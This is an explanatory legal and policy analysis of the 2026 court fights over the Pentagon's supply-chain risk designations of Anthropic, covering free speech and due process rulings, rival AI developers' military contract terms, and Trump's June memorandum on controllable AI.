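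In June, parts of the agency lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, for a reason unrelated to the removal memo. The administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company had to pull back its most advanced models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. The red teams lost it too, because their authority to use it came from Anthropic's early-access programme. The agency may have kept older versions. Michael had feared that Anthropic would cut the military off from a model it relied on, but the closest known case resulted from the administration's own order.

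By September, members of the Trump administration were publicly contradicting each other about Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". The next day Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lutnick had no say over the designation, and he may have been thinking of other disputes with the company. But his comments contradicted the claim that Anthropic was hostile to the government, which Michael's case for expecting sabotage depended on.

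## Choosing a supplier or punishing one

Anthropic has never disputed that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. It sued because Trump and Hegseth went much further than that, and because it believed they were punishing it for criticising them in public. Judge Lin agreed, but the D.C. Circuit, which reviewed only the section 4713 designation, concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

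### Where a buyer's choice ends

A private customer can generally drop a supplier over its owner's opinions, but a government customer has less freedom because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish speech. In 1996 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a rubbish hauler in Kansas, who said he had lost a county contract for criticising the commissioners. He had no right to keep the contract, but the county could not end it in retaliation. In such cases, courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. This approach, called the Pickering test after an earlier case about a schoolteacher, gives the government some leeway because an agency has to manage the people who work for it.

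A refusal to buy becomes retaliation when an official makes it because of the supplier's speech. The breadth of the refusal is evidence of that motive. If the Pentagon worries that Claude will disobey an order in combat, it can take Claude off its networks. That worry doesn't explain two of the effects Lin described in March: the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

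Lin held in August that the Pickering test did not apply, because the government had used its power to regulate and not just its power to buy. The government's lawyers had conceded that the test does not cover measures beyond keeping or ending contracts, and that she should consider Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation together. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example is meant to deter others, presumably AI companies and defence contractors, which has little to do with managing one supplier.

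The second concession helped Anthropic a great deal, because a decision to keep Claude out of military systems looks much more like a purchasing decision when it stands alone than when it accompanies a ban across every agency and a boycott by every contractor. Just Security similarly argued that courts would have strong reasons to defer to a judgment that Claude was unfit for sensitive military work, but that this case looked different because the Pentagon had used the designation to punish advocacy.

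### The ban on contractors' other business

Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic most clearly went beyond choosing a supplier. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order and asked Lin to treat it as having no legal effect. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he had no power to order it.

This argument relied on a rule that courts review only an agency's final actions, those that complete its decision-making process and have legal consequences. Lin found that the post was final. The head of the department had written it without qualification and made it effective immediately, and several law firms had warned clients that they might need to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. She compared the post to a press release in which the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop considering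 certain studies that tested pesticides on people. The D.C. Circuit treated that release as a binding rule in 2003.

Lin also answered that courts could never strike down an unauthorised order if the lack of authority made it unreviewable. She ruled the ban unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit did not revive it. Katsas described Hegseth's post as announcing an intention to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain, and upheld only that exclusion.

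### The free speech argument

Under the rule Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

According to Reason, Katsas stated a three-part test whose last part required Anthropic to prove that its speech "caused" the action against it. The difference from Lin's test could matter if Hegseth acted out of anger at both the refusal and the publicity. Under Lin's test, once the publicity counts as a substantial motive, the government has to prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same result.

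The government argued that the case involved only a contract dispute, not speech. Lin rejected this, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. The first, from 2018, recognised that bargaining between a state and a public-sector union can involve matters of great public concern. In the second, from 2024, the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the dispute as only about business dealings. Lin found that Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern even when the discussion starts with one contract.

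Katsas agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI, but he treated the refusal to sign as separate from that advocacy. Lin counted the company's explanations of its red lines as speech, including those it gave the Pentagon in private. Her approach makes it hard for a government buyer to react to a refusal without also reacting to protected speech, because a supplier can hardly refuse a term without saying so and usually gives a reason. Katsas's approach avoids this problem, but it makes it easier for an official who resents a supplier's criticism to say that only the refusal mattered.

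The courts did not disagree that the exclusion could chill speech. The government did not contest the point in California, and Katsas wrote that the exclusion "plainly qualifies" as a materially adverse action. Lin also cited a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

Katsas relied mainly on the order of events in rejecting speech as the motive. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it a large award. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. Hegseth acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term on February 26. All three judges had already leaned this way in April, when they described Anthropic's refusal as the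 "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not cause the exclusion, but much weaker evidence that its public criticism of the Pentagon in this dispute did not. Amodei refused the term and criticised the demand in the same statement, so Hegseth's action the next day followed both.

Lin gave more weight to what had happened before that statement. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and the company had defended them in private emails for months. She found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. But this doesn't rule out Katsas's explanation. A buyer may put up with a refusal while it hopes to change the supplier's mind, then act when a deadline passes. Hegseth had set a deadline of February 27, which explains the timing without reference to speech.

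Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused the term in silence. Lin replied that the government had to show the Pentagon would have taken the same steps anyway, not just that it could have.

Lin's first reason is not very convincing. The lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to suit its own moral views "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have prevented the designation. But Hegseth had told Amodei that the designation would follow if Anthropic refused, which suggests that accepting would have prevented it. The lawyers' account of the risk came later and is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done that Friday.

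The lawyers' statement still left the government with a dilemma. If Anthropic's signature would have ended the danger, the danger was probably not secret sabotage, since a saboteur can sign a contract. If it would not have, the refusal to sign was not the real reason for the designation. Katsas avoided this dilemma by reading section 4713 to cover open restrictions as well as sabotage. On that reading, Anthropic's agreement would have removed much of the risk, so its refusal would naturally lead to exclusion.

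Anthropic's public stance may have mattered more for some measures than for others. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, so the Pentagon would probably have dropped Claude even if Anthropic had refused those terms quietly. A quiet refusal seems less likely to have led the president to ban Claude from the housing and treasury departments, or to have led Hegseth to order a boycott within about an hour.

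### The words in the Pentagon's file

Hegseth's post supports both readings. He complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which Lin took as evidence that he was punishing the company for its views. Katsas called such phrases "pungent" but wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He noted that in the same post Hegseth had also demanded full access to Claude for every lawful purpose and had called Anthropic a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

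The judges also disagreed about what Trump and Hegseth meant when they accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin thought they meant public pressure, because the private talks had been courteous and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But Trump's sentence went on to accuse Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon "to obey their Terms of Service", which is about the contract and supports Katsas's reading.

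Michael's memo is harder for the government to explain because he was giving official reasons, not posting on social media. He complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and cited public statements by its chief executive. His conclusion gave four reasons for the increased risk, including the company's hostility "through the press."

Lin wrote that Michael had raised the risk level "principally" because of Anthropic's publicity. That overstates the publicity's role, since Michael listed the contract terms first and did not rank his reasons. But Lin's test required only that speech be a substantial motive. Michael was advising the decision-maker, and his written statement that the publicity increased the risk comes close to meeting that test.

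Katsas's explanation, as Reason quoted it at length, addresses Hegseth's post but not Michael's remarks about the press. This is a serious gap because, according to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon's reasons for the section 4713 designation also came largely from Michael's memo. A buyer may reasonably distrust a supplier that leaks confidential negotiations, but in the passages Lin quoted, Michael objects to publicity in general. The Pentagon had sought publicity too. During the talks with Anthropic, news reports quoted Hegseth as rejecting AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

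### The "very close" email

Michael sent Amodei the "very close" email the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and Lin found it hard to reconcile with any real fear of sabotage. The email was not in the Pentagon's file, so she admitted it separately as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. She said she would have reached the same result without it.

Government lawyers argued that the continued negotiations were evidence against retaliation, because officials bent on punishing speech would have stopped talking to Anthropic. Lin disagreed, because she thought the government was publicly punishing the company for its criticism while privately pursuing negotiations that might succeed. She wrote that the government might well have made a deal quietly after punishing Anthropic, and that this would only support a finding of retaliation.

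The email seems stronger as evidence against the sabotage theory than as evidence about speech. Nobody who expected a supplier to sabotage its software would be eager to sign a new contract with it. But Michael's eagerness also suggests that the contract mattered most to him, which fits Katsas's view. He wrote that he was "running out of time", perhaps because he hoped to settle before the designation took effect.

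The email also complicates Katsas's timeline. He wrote that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down, yet the two men were still exchanging drafts after Hegseth's deadline had passed and he had made his decision. Hegseth may have lost patience before Michael did, or he may have cared more about the public quarrel. The email doesn't show which, because it records only Michael's thinking.

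Lin reached the same result under the more lenient Pickering test. She found that even if the Pentagon had sincerely distrusted Anthropic, the measures went far beyond what a hypothetical risk of sabotage could justify. At the hearing, a government lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no on whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin held that existing law forbids ending a contract for that reason.

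The judge distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, upheld one of Trump's orders that government employees' unions had claimed was retaliatory. The hostile remarks in that case were in talking points that accompanied the order, and the order itself had a legitimate security purpose. In Anthropic's case, the directives themselves contained the hostile language.

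### Notice before or after

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. An official's insult triggers this protection only if the official also takes away a legal right or benefit, a combination that lawyers call "stigma-plus". In a 1971 case, Wisconsin officials had posted the names of people they considered excessive drinkers, which barred shops from selling them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that those people were entitled to a hearing.

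Lin found both elements in Anthropic's case. The designation officially treated the company as an adversary of the United States, and the three measures took away its right to be considered for government work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, on August 18. It concerned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies".

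Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision. The main exception is for emergencies, as when the government freezes a terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Lin found no such urgency. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and the Pentagon controlled when it installed new models. An earlier hearing would also have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistake about its access to Claude.

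The government answered that Hegseth's letter had given Anthropic 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and that the company could also sue. It added that section 3252 allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses. Lin replied that obeying the statute does not excuse violating the Constitution. The secrecy argument was also weak because the government later filed its whole record on the court's public docket. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often skip advance notice under section 3252, for instance when the supplier is a foreign company without due process rights.

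Hegseth warned Anthropic's executives on February 24 what would happen if they refused his terms, and they had three days to decide. Anthropic therefore knew it might be designated, but it had no notice that the Pentagon would accuse it of being able to disable Claude, so it had no opportunity to answer the accusation.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, which allows late notice in urgent cases if the supplier can respond as soon as practicable afterwards. The court held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to object.

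The different statutes explain only part of this disagreement, because the same constitutional rule applies to both. The ruling also seems hard to reconcile with Hesai. According to Lin's summary, the appeals court held in that case that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and hear from a company before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a particular need for urgency. The court also refused to presume that an earlier response from the company would have made no difference. Anthropic seems to have noticed Hesai quickly, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for its case shows that its lawyers sent the judges a newly issued decision on August 19, the day after Hesai.

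The two can be reconciled. Hegseth had claimed urgency under a statute that permits delayed notice, and the Pentagon had already considered and rejected Anthropic's response by the time the court ruled, so a court may have less reason to guess what an earlier response would have achieved. But this reasoning makes it easy for an official to avoid giving advance notice by acting first and rejecting the objections later.

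### The course of the lawsuits

| Date (2026) | California: section 3252 and the two posts | Washington: section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in Lin's court | Anthropic petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks all three measures | |
| April 2 | The injunction takes effect and the government appeals | |
| April 8 | | The court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
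| May 19 | | Three judges hear arguments |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | | The court rejects Anthropic's challenge, 2–1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In March, Lin wrote that the government's measures appeared "designed to punish" Anthropic (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). The government appealed Lin's injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

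The April decision in Washington covered only the interim period and did not settle who was right. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They gave more weight to the risk of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

The arguments in May suggested how the panel would divide. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company. She later dissented only on the meaning of the statute, so just two of the three judges decided the free speech claim.

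Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The company warned that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed Anthropic, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

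Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless thought the full court would probably grant this one, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the full court is less deferential than this panel was. The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by late November.

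The California case closed in the trial court on August 27, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the final judgment.

### What Lin ordered

The government asked Lin to send the section 3252 designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. She canceled it instead, along with Hegseth's post. The D.C. Circuit had left Hesai's label in place, but the Pentagon's only error in that case was procedural. Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 at all, so correcting the procedure could not have fixed the designation. The government also could not point to any harm from the injunction, which had been in force for almost five months.

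Lin decided that Anthropic also needed a permanent injunction, because cancelling the designation would not stop civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order or prevent new retaliation. Trump was not a defendant, so the relief applied to the agencies. She left the exact terms to a separate order and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.

Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. She also found that five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps, so their actions were not final enough to support one of Anthropic's claims. The free speech and due process rulings still applied to these agencies.

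### What remains of the two memos

The March removal memo has little independent force left. Lin held that the Pentagon broke the law when it ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products on the basis of Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, and the order she described was the March memo. The Pentagon had also already replaced that memo with the April memo, which Lin did not discuss.

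The April memo is much easier to defend, although it is not publicly known which law it cites. The Pentagon hardly needs a designation to remove Claude from its own computers. Lin repeatedly said that the military could switch to another supplier by lawful means, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California had written the March injunction to allow this. Anthropic could argue that the April memo continues the same retaliation, but it would have to explain why an ordinary buyer could not have made the same choice.

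The ban on contractors depends on section 4713. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that it was risky for the department or its contractors to integrate Claude into the department's systems. If the Pentagon defends the contractor ban as part of the section 4713 designation, Lin cannot set it aside, even though she found that Hegseth's motives that same week were retaliatory.

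Both memos' deadlines have now passed, so the April memo works mainly as a ban on bringing Claude back. A military office wanting to use Claude again would presumably need an exemption from Davies. Contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. Their civilian business is unaffected, because neither memo covered it and Lin struck down the post that did.

If the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, it would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would remain in force unless the judges suspended it. If Anthropic then won on free speech or on the meaning of section 4713, the contractor ban would lose its known legal basis. If it won only on due process, the court might do what it did for Hesai and leave the designation in place while the Pentagon gave the company a proper hearing.

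## What the order means for AI developers' usage policies

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Other AI developers also have usage policies, and most of them want government work. For them, the dispute matters mainly as a test of the government's power to change what a developer forbids.

### Five kinds of pressure

By early March the administration had used or threatened five kinds of pressure on Anthropic. They differ greatly in how much they would harm a developer and how well the law supports them.

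| Pressure | Cost to the developer | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Its sales to that agency | Strong, unless officials do it to punish speech |
| Requiring a contract term | Nothing if it accepts, the sale if it refuses | Strong for an agency's own contracts |
| Excluding it from other companies' government contracts | Its sales to contractors for that work | Needs a statute; upheld under section 4713, struck down under section 3252 |
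| Cutting off its other customers | Possibly most of its revenue | None that the government could name |
| Compelling it to supply | Control over its own product | Untested against an AI usage policy |

Declining to buy is legally the safest of these options, but it gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. The company's direct award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Particle News put Anthropic's annualised revenue in February (roughly a recent month's sales times twelve) at about $14 billion, so losing the award would have cost the company less than 1% of that.

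A boycott by every military contractor might well have changed Anthropic's mind, but Hegseth had no power to order one. Excluding a supplier from other companies' Pentagon contracts is a narrower measure, but it can still cost the supplier far more than losing its own contract. The D.C. Circuit has now held that the Pentagon may do this under section 4713 without showing bad intent, which is probably the dispute's most important legal result for other developers.

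Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has considered it. The Act's best-known power lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before others. Under existing rules, a company can normally refuse such an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, although the government can override that exception. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

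Compulsion would also have required more work for some changes to Claude than for others. The two restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in a contract, so an order cancelling them would have required no engineering. If the Pentagon had wanted a model that never refused a lawful request, Anthropic's staff would have had to train one. That is much closer to forcing a company to make a new product, and it raises a free speech problem. TechNet and the other trade associations argued in April that the Pentagon was already "compelling the company to alter its expressive product". According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a rival of Amodei, said on the day of the deadline that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Act.

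In June, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out "forever" (Fortune, 2026). If he meant it, Anthropic could not get back in by dropping its restrictions, so the exclusion no longer gives it a reason to drop them. The exclusion can still influence companies that have not yet refused the Pentagon anything.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has published more of its terms than any other developer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the day after Hegseth's deadline, said the company had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reported that observers guessed OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, or even ineffective, because Hegseth had just refused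 to concede the two shared red lines to Anthropic.

OpenAI's written limits on autonomous weapons are weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic banned the use outright, while under OpenAI's contract its models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the contract doesn't either. The Pentagon's main directive on the subject calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot.

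OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its restrictions. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control has no date. Unless an unpublished part of the contract ties that clause to the current rules, the Pentagon could argue that a new policy changes what the clause forbids. This matters now because Trump told Hegseth in June to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, by September 3.

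OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon reaches it through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install it on "edge" devices such as drones. This is an obstacle to using the model in weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams their radios, because those weapons cannot depend on a distant server. It is less of an obstacle for weapons with a reliable link and time to wait for an answer.

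The surveillance terms improved after publication. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law, which did little to address Amodei's complaint that existing law permits too much. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman negotiated stricter language after widespread criticism. The March 2 version forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

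That wording covers the bought records that worried Amodei most, but it applies only to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. It would not cover Anthropic's more technical concern, that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The passage also begins "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting whatever the law permits. The more specific sentence about bought data is a good argument against that reading, which would leave the sentence with almost no effect.

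OpenAI's arrangement is difficult to reconcile with the Pentagon's fear of interference by a supplier. The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model. It also runs and updates classifiers, programs that check how people are using the model, and its own cleared engineers are involved. These terms give OpenAI more technical control over a working model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so the switch increased a supplier's ability to interfere.

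Michael also argued that Anthropic had become hostile. A supplier that has agreed to every lawful use has less reason to interfere with any of them. But this argument makes the Pentagon's case depend almost entirely on its trust in the supplier, and very little on the technology.

### Google, xAI and the rest

In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract is classified, so the public knows its terms only from anonymous sources. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides also agreed that the government shouldn't use the models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google got no veto over how it uses them.

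If that report is accurate, the wording offers less protection than it seems to. "Appropriate" is undefined, and the condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the Pentagon could monitor Americans on a large scale as long as someone suitable supervised. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own.

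xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, Fortune (2026) reported in May, which left Anthropic as the only AI lab to refuse. None of the four seems to have published its wording. The label "any lawful use" may therefore cover quite different contracts, as it does for OpenAI and Google.

| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
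| Anthropic (refused by the Pentagon) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Set in training; no access after delivery |
| OpenAI (published) | No deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | Banned only where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Google (reported) | "Shouldn't", perhaps unless properly supervised | "Shouldn't", without appropriate human control | Google adjusts them on request |
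| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Hegseth's January strategy had called for models "free from usage policy constraints". Even OpenAI's terms fail that test if the phrase is taken literally. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some limits on surveillance from a company that had first agreed to the phrase "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic. Anthropic might have been able to get similar language by agreeing to "all lawful purposes" first, but it would still have had to give up its outright ban on autonomous weapons.

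### Trump's June memorandum

On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum that applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" where it came from (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026).

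Two passages in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) matter for usage policies. In the first, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". In the second, he told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but its head must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

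This provision of Trump's memorandum concerns a company's *capability* to stop or change a system, which a contract clause does not give it. Anthropic's two restrictions arguably comply, because the company could not see how the military used Claude Gov or switch it off. News reports and analysts described the provision more broadly, as a rule against restricting the government's use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that agencies must drop companies that repeatedly limit such use. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) noted that Trump did not require agencies to adopt the "all lawful uses" standard or to label uncooperative companies as supply chain risks.

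OpenAI's published arrangement complies less clearly, because a company that serves its model through the cloud and updates the filters around it can, at least in principle, stop some uses of it. Whether the arrangement complies depends largely on whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" limits the whole list or only "materially modify". If it limits the whole list, OpenAI complies as long as the Pentagon has approved its safeguards. If it limits only "materially modify", almost any developer that hosts its own model would have trouble complying.

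Officials are unlikely to read the memorandum in a way that condemns a supplier they like and clears one they have banned. The memorandum opens with a policy that AI must be "steerable" and "controllable", terms vague enough for officials to use against a developer whose model refuses too much. Its practical effect will come from contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration clearly wanted to be able to remove contractors more easily, and that she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause".

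Shanahan thought the memorandum might give the administration a second chance to cancel Anthropic's contracts if it lost in court, but Tillipman thought that was unlikely to work. Tillipman's view seems sounder for the California case, since a new policy would not undo a finding that officials had acted out of retaliation. But the memorandum gives future officials a way to avoid section 4713. Ending a contract "for convenience", which the government can generally do without proving a breach, is much simpler than declaring a company a national security threat.

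In the memorandum, Trump also told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, which weakens any one vendor's bargaining position without punishing anyone. He ruled out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this ban is weaker than Anthropic's restriction because a president can authorise surveillance that the law allows, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce the ban in court.

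### A clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration tried to go further, then largely retreated. In March it circulated a draft clause for all its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". According to the law firm Baker Botts, it would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including developers' safety policies.

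This would have extended the Pentagon's demand to ordinary office software. Baker Botts gave the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to promise that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, even though it had accepted that developer's standard click-through terms and could not negotiate them. Such a company could comply only if the developer changed its usage policy for everyone or offered a separate government version.

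The draft also barred AI systems from refusing to answer because of the contractor's or developer's own discretionary policies, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Nearly all commercial models are trained to decline some requests, so a single refusal might have broken the contract. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal in a letter, *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

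The agency published a new draft in June without either provision. In this draft, the government's licence covers only the purposes set out in each contract, and only the features that the developer sells commercially. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed further protections for contractors, including written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause. It is unclear whether the agency has since made the clause final.

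The retreat suggests that the Pentagon's terms do not carry over easily to the rest of the government. The Pentagon was dealing directly with a few large developers that could write special terms for it, while civilian agencies mostly buy AI inside other products, from companies that do not control the model. The redraft came less than two weeks after Trump's June memorandum, so the administration was tightening its demands on national security suppliers while relaxing them for other suppliers.

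### Limits in law

Congress could settle the argument over the two restrictions by enacting or rejecting them. Axios reported in late April that Congress had stalled on military AI, and that without new laws the companies' contracts could still leave room for loopholes and workarounds. Neither restriction seems to have become law since then.

Congress could model a surveillance law on OpenAI's March wording and ban every agency from deliberately monitoring Americans with bought personal data. It could also require a person to approve each target for a weapon, which would go beyond the Pentagon's directive but could become outdated. Amodei objected that present models are unreliable, so a requirement that expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it would fit his objection better than a permanent ban.

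### Who should set the limits

The case for the Pentagon rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company whose rules restrict what the military may do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quoted Judge Katsas making the point in constitutional terms. He said that in a republic the president and the Defense Secretary have to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Michael made much the same point to CBS, saying that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

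Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at CSIS, told Michigan Public that Pentagon contractors don't usually decide how the military uses their products, because otherwise "you'd be negotiating use cases for every contract". A modern operation may depend on hundreds of suppliers. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would need legal advice to work out which equipment they could use on which mission.

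Anthropic's usual answer, that the Pentagon could buy from another company, holds only as long as another company is willing to sell. Altman said in February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that other companies had independently reached the same view. If all the leading developers had kept those limits, a few executives would in effect have decided national policy on autonomous weapons. The military could have used open-weight models or built its own, both of which Trump's memorandum allows, but it might have had to accept weaker models.

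The accountability argument has a weak point, though. The word "lawful" suggests limits set by elected legislators, but much of the detail on autonomous weapons is in a directive that the Defense Secretary can rewrite. Michael told CBS that federal law and Pentagon policies already barred the uses Anthropic was worried about. If only a policy bars a use, "any lawful use" leaves that limit to the Defense Secretary, who may later want to remove it. The secretary, unlike Amodei, answers to an elected president, but that is a much weaker check than a vote in Congress.

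The accountability of elected officials is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy another model, but it does not determine which kind of pressure those officials should use. Anthropic's critics in the administration needed another reason to treat the company's refusal as a threat to national security.

The case against the Pentagon is strongest on the precedent for other companies. In its first statement on Hegseth's post, on February 27, Anthropic warned that the designation would "set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government". The trade associations wrote that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a supply chain finding while skipping the required steps, "then the procurement framework Congress built protects no one." They overstated the breadth of this finding by calling it government-wide, when Hegseth applied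 it only to Pentagon contracts. Judge Henderson's warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label is more careful and harder to answer.

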